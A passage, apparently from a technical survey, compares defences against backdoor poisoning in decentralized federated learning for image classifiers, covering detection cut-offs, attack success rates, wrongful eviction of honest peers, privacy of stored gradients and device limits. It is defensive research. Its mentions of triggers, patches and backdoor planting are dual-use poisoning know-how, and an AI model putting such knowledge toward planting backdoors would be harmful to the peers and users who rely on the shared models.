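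ARGUS handles this better, because calibrating its similarity cut-off requires no access to the trigger and takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, the calibrated cut-off of 0.42 gave an ASR of 2.9 per cent and a cut-off of 0.57 gave 5.7 per cent, so small errors did little harm. Larger errors did more harm. At 0.27, peers rejected 38 per cent of all models instead of 13 per cent, and at 0.72 the ASR was 48 per cent.

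For other methods, a peer could plant a backdoor in a private copy of its model and look for settings that remove it. This would require extra training, and settings that remove a fixed patch might not remove an optimised trigger.

### Honest peers with unusual data

Screening can also exclude honest peers whose data are unusual, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease. Neighbours that reject such a peer's model lose the benefit of its data. If the peer also rejects their models, its own model suffers too. In *BackDFL*, UBAR rejected so many honest models on smartphone movement data that the worst peer's accuracy fell to 76 per cent.

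A defence can reject many honest models without much loss of average accuracy. In tests with eight triggers, ARGUS rejected between 27 and 40 per cent of honest models on FEMNIST, where handwriting differs from peer to peer, compared with at most 2.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on FEMNIST was still within about a percentage point of that achieved with a perfect defence.

Repeated false alarms could still have lasting effects. With the settings used, a peer suspects a neighbour after two rejections in a row and evicts it after one more within the next three rounds. If each honest model had an independent 30 per cent chance of rejection, a peer would evict an honest neighbour after about 25 rounds on average, well before the 80 rounds of FEMNIST training ended. At the 1.1 per cent rate that Biswas and colleagues report for their main CIFAR-10 tests, eviction would almost never happen.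 The FEMNIST calculation may overstate the risk, because the reported rejections may include models from neighbours already suspected or evicted. Even so, a peer with uneven data should probably make eviction temporary.

### What stored records may reveal

Peers avoid sharing their data, but the gradients they send can still reveal training examples. A peer can already study its neighbours' gradients and secretly save them. Defences that need a history of past gradients require honest peers to store them too, and a thief or later intruder could find those records.

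GPD's running totals are probably less revealing than separate gradients, because each total combines many rounds and each estimate already mixes several peers' data. PDLRecover needs the gradients from each round separately, and enough participants acting together could reconstruct them from their secret shares. If someone withdraws their data from training, deleting the original examples would not delete these records.

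ARGUS poses a different risk, because a peer that raises a false alarm may send malicious peers a patch derived partly from its own images. It is unclear how much a patch reveals. FL-WBC avoids these problems because the two earlier sets of parameters it stores come from the peer's own training and never leave the device.

### Phones, vehicles and sensors

Phones can train while charging, so a few extra gradient passes may be acceptable. Memory and mobile data are tighter limits. For the example network, weight decay, BALANCE and FL-WBC's 88 MB look manageable, but storing 2.9 GB of models does not. ARGUS might suit a task with few classes and few neighbours, but a ninefold increase in training time would be hard to justify on battery power.

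Vehicles usually have more power and memory, so they could run LeadFL or sharpness-aware training and hold ten models at once. But their neighbours change as they drive. GPD's records and ARGUS's evictions are most useful when the same peers meet repeatedly, so a car may do better with checks that need only the latest model. Slow radio links favour TASER, which sends smaller messages, over GPD, which doubles traffic.

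Many small sensors have less than a megabyte of working memory. Even a network of 90,000 parameters takes up 0.36 MB, and its gradient takes the same amount, which leaves too little room for FL-WBC's two extra copies. Weight decay is the most realistic correction for such devices. Hospitals with their own servers could run ARGUS or store a large history, but the privacy of the stored records may matter more to them than the storage space.
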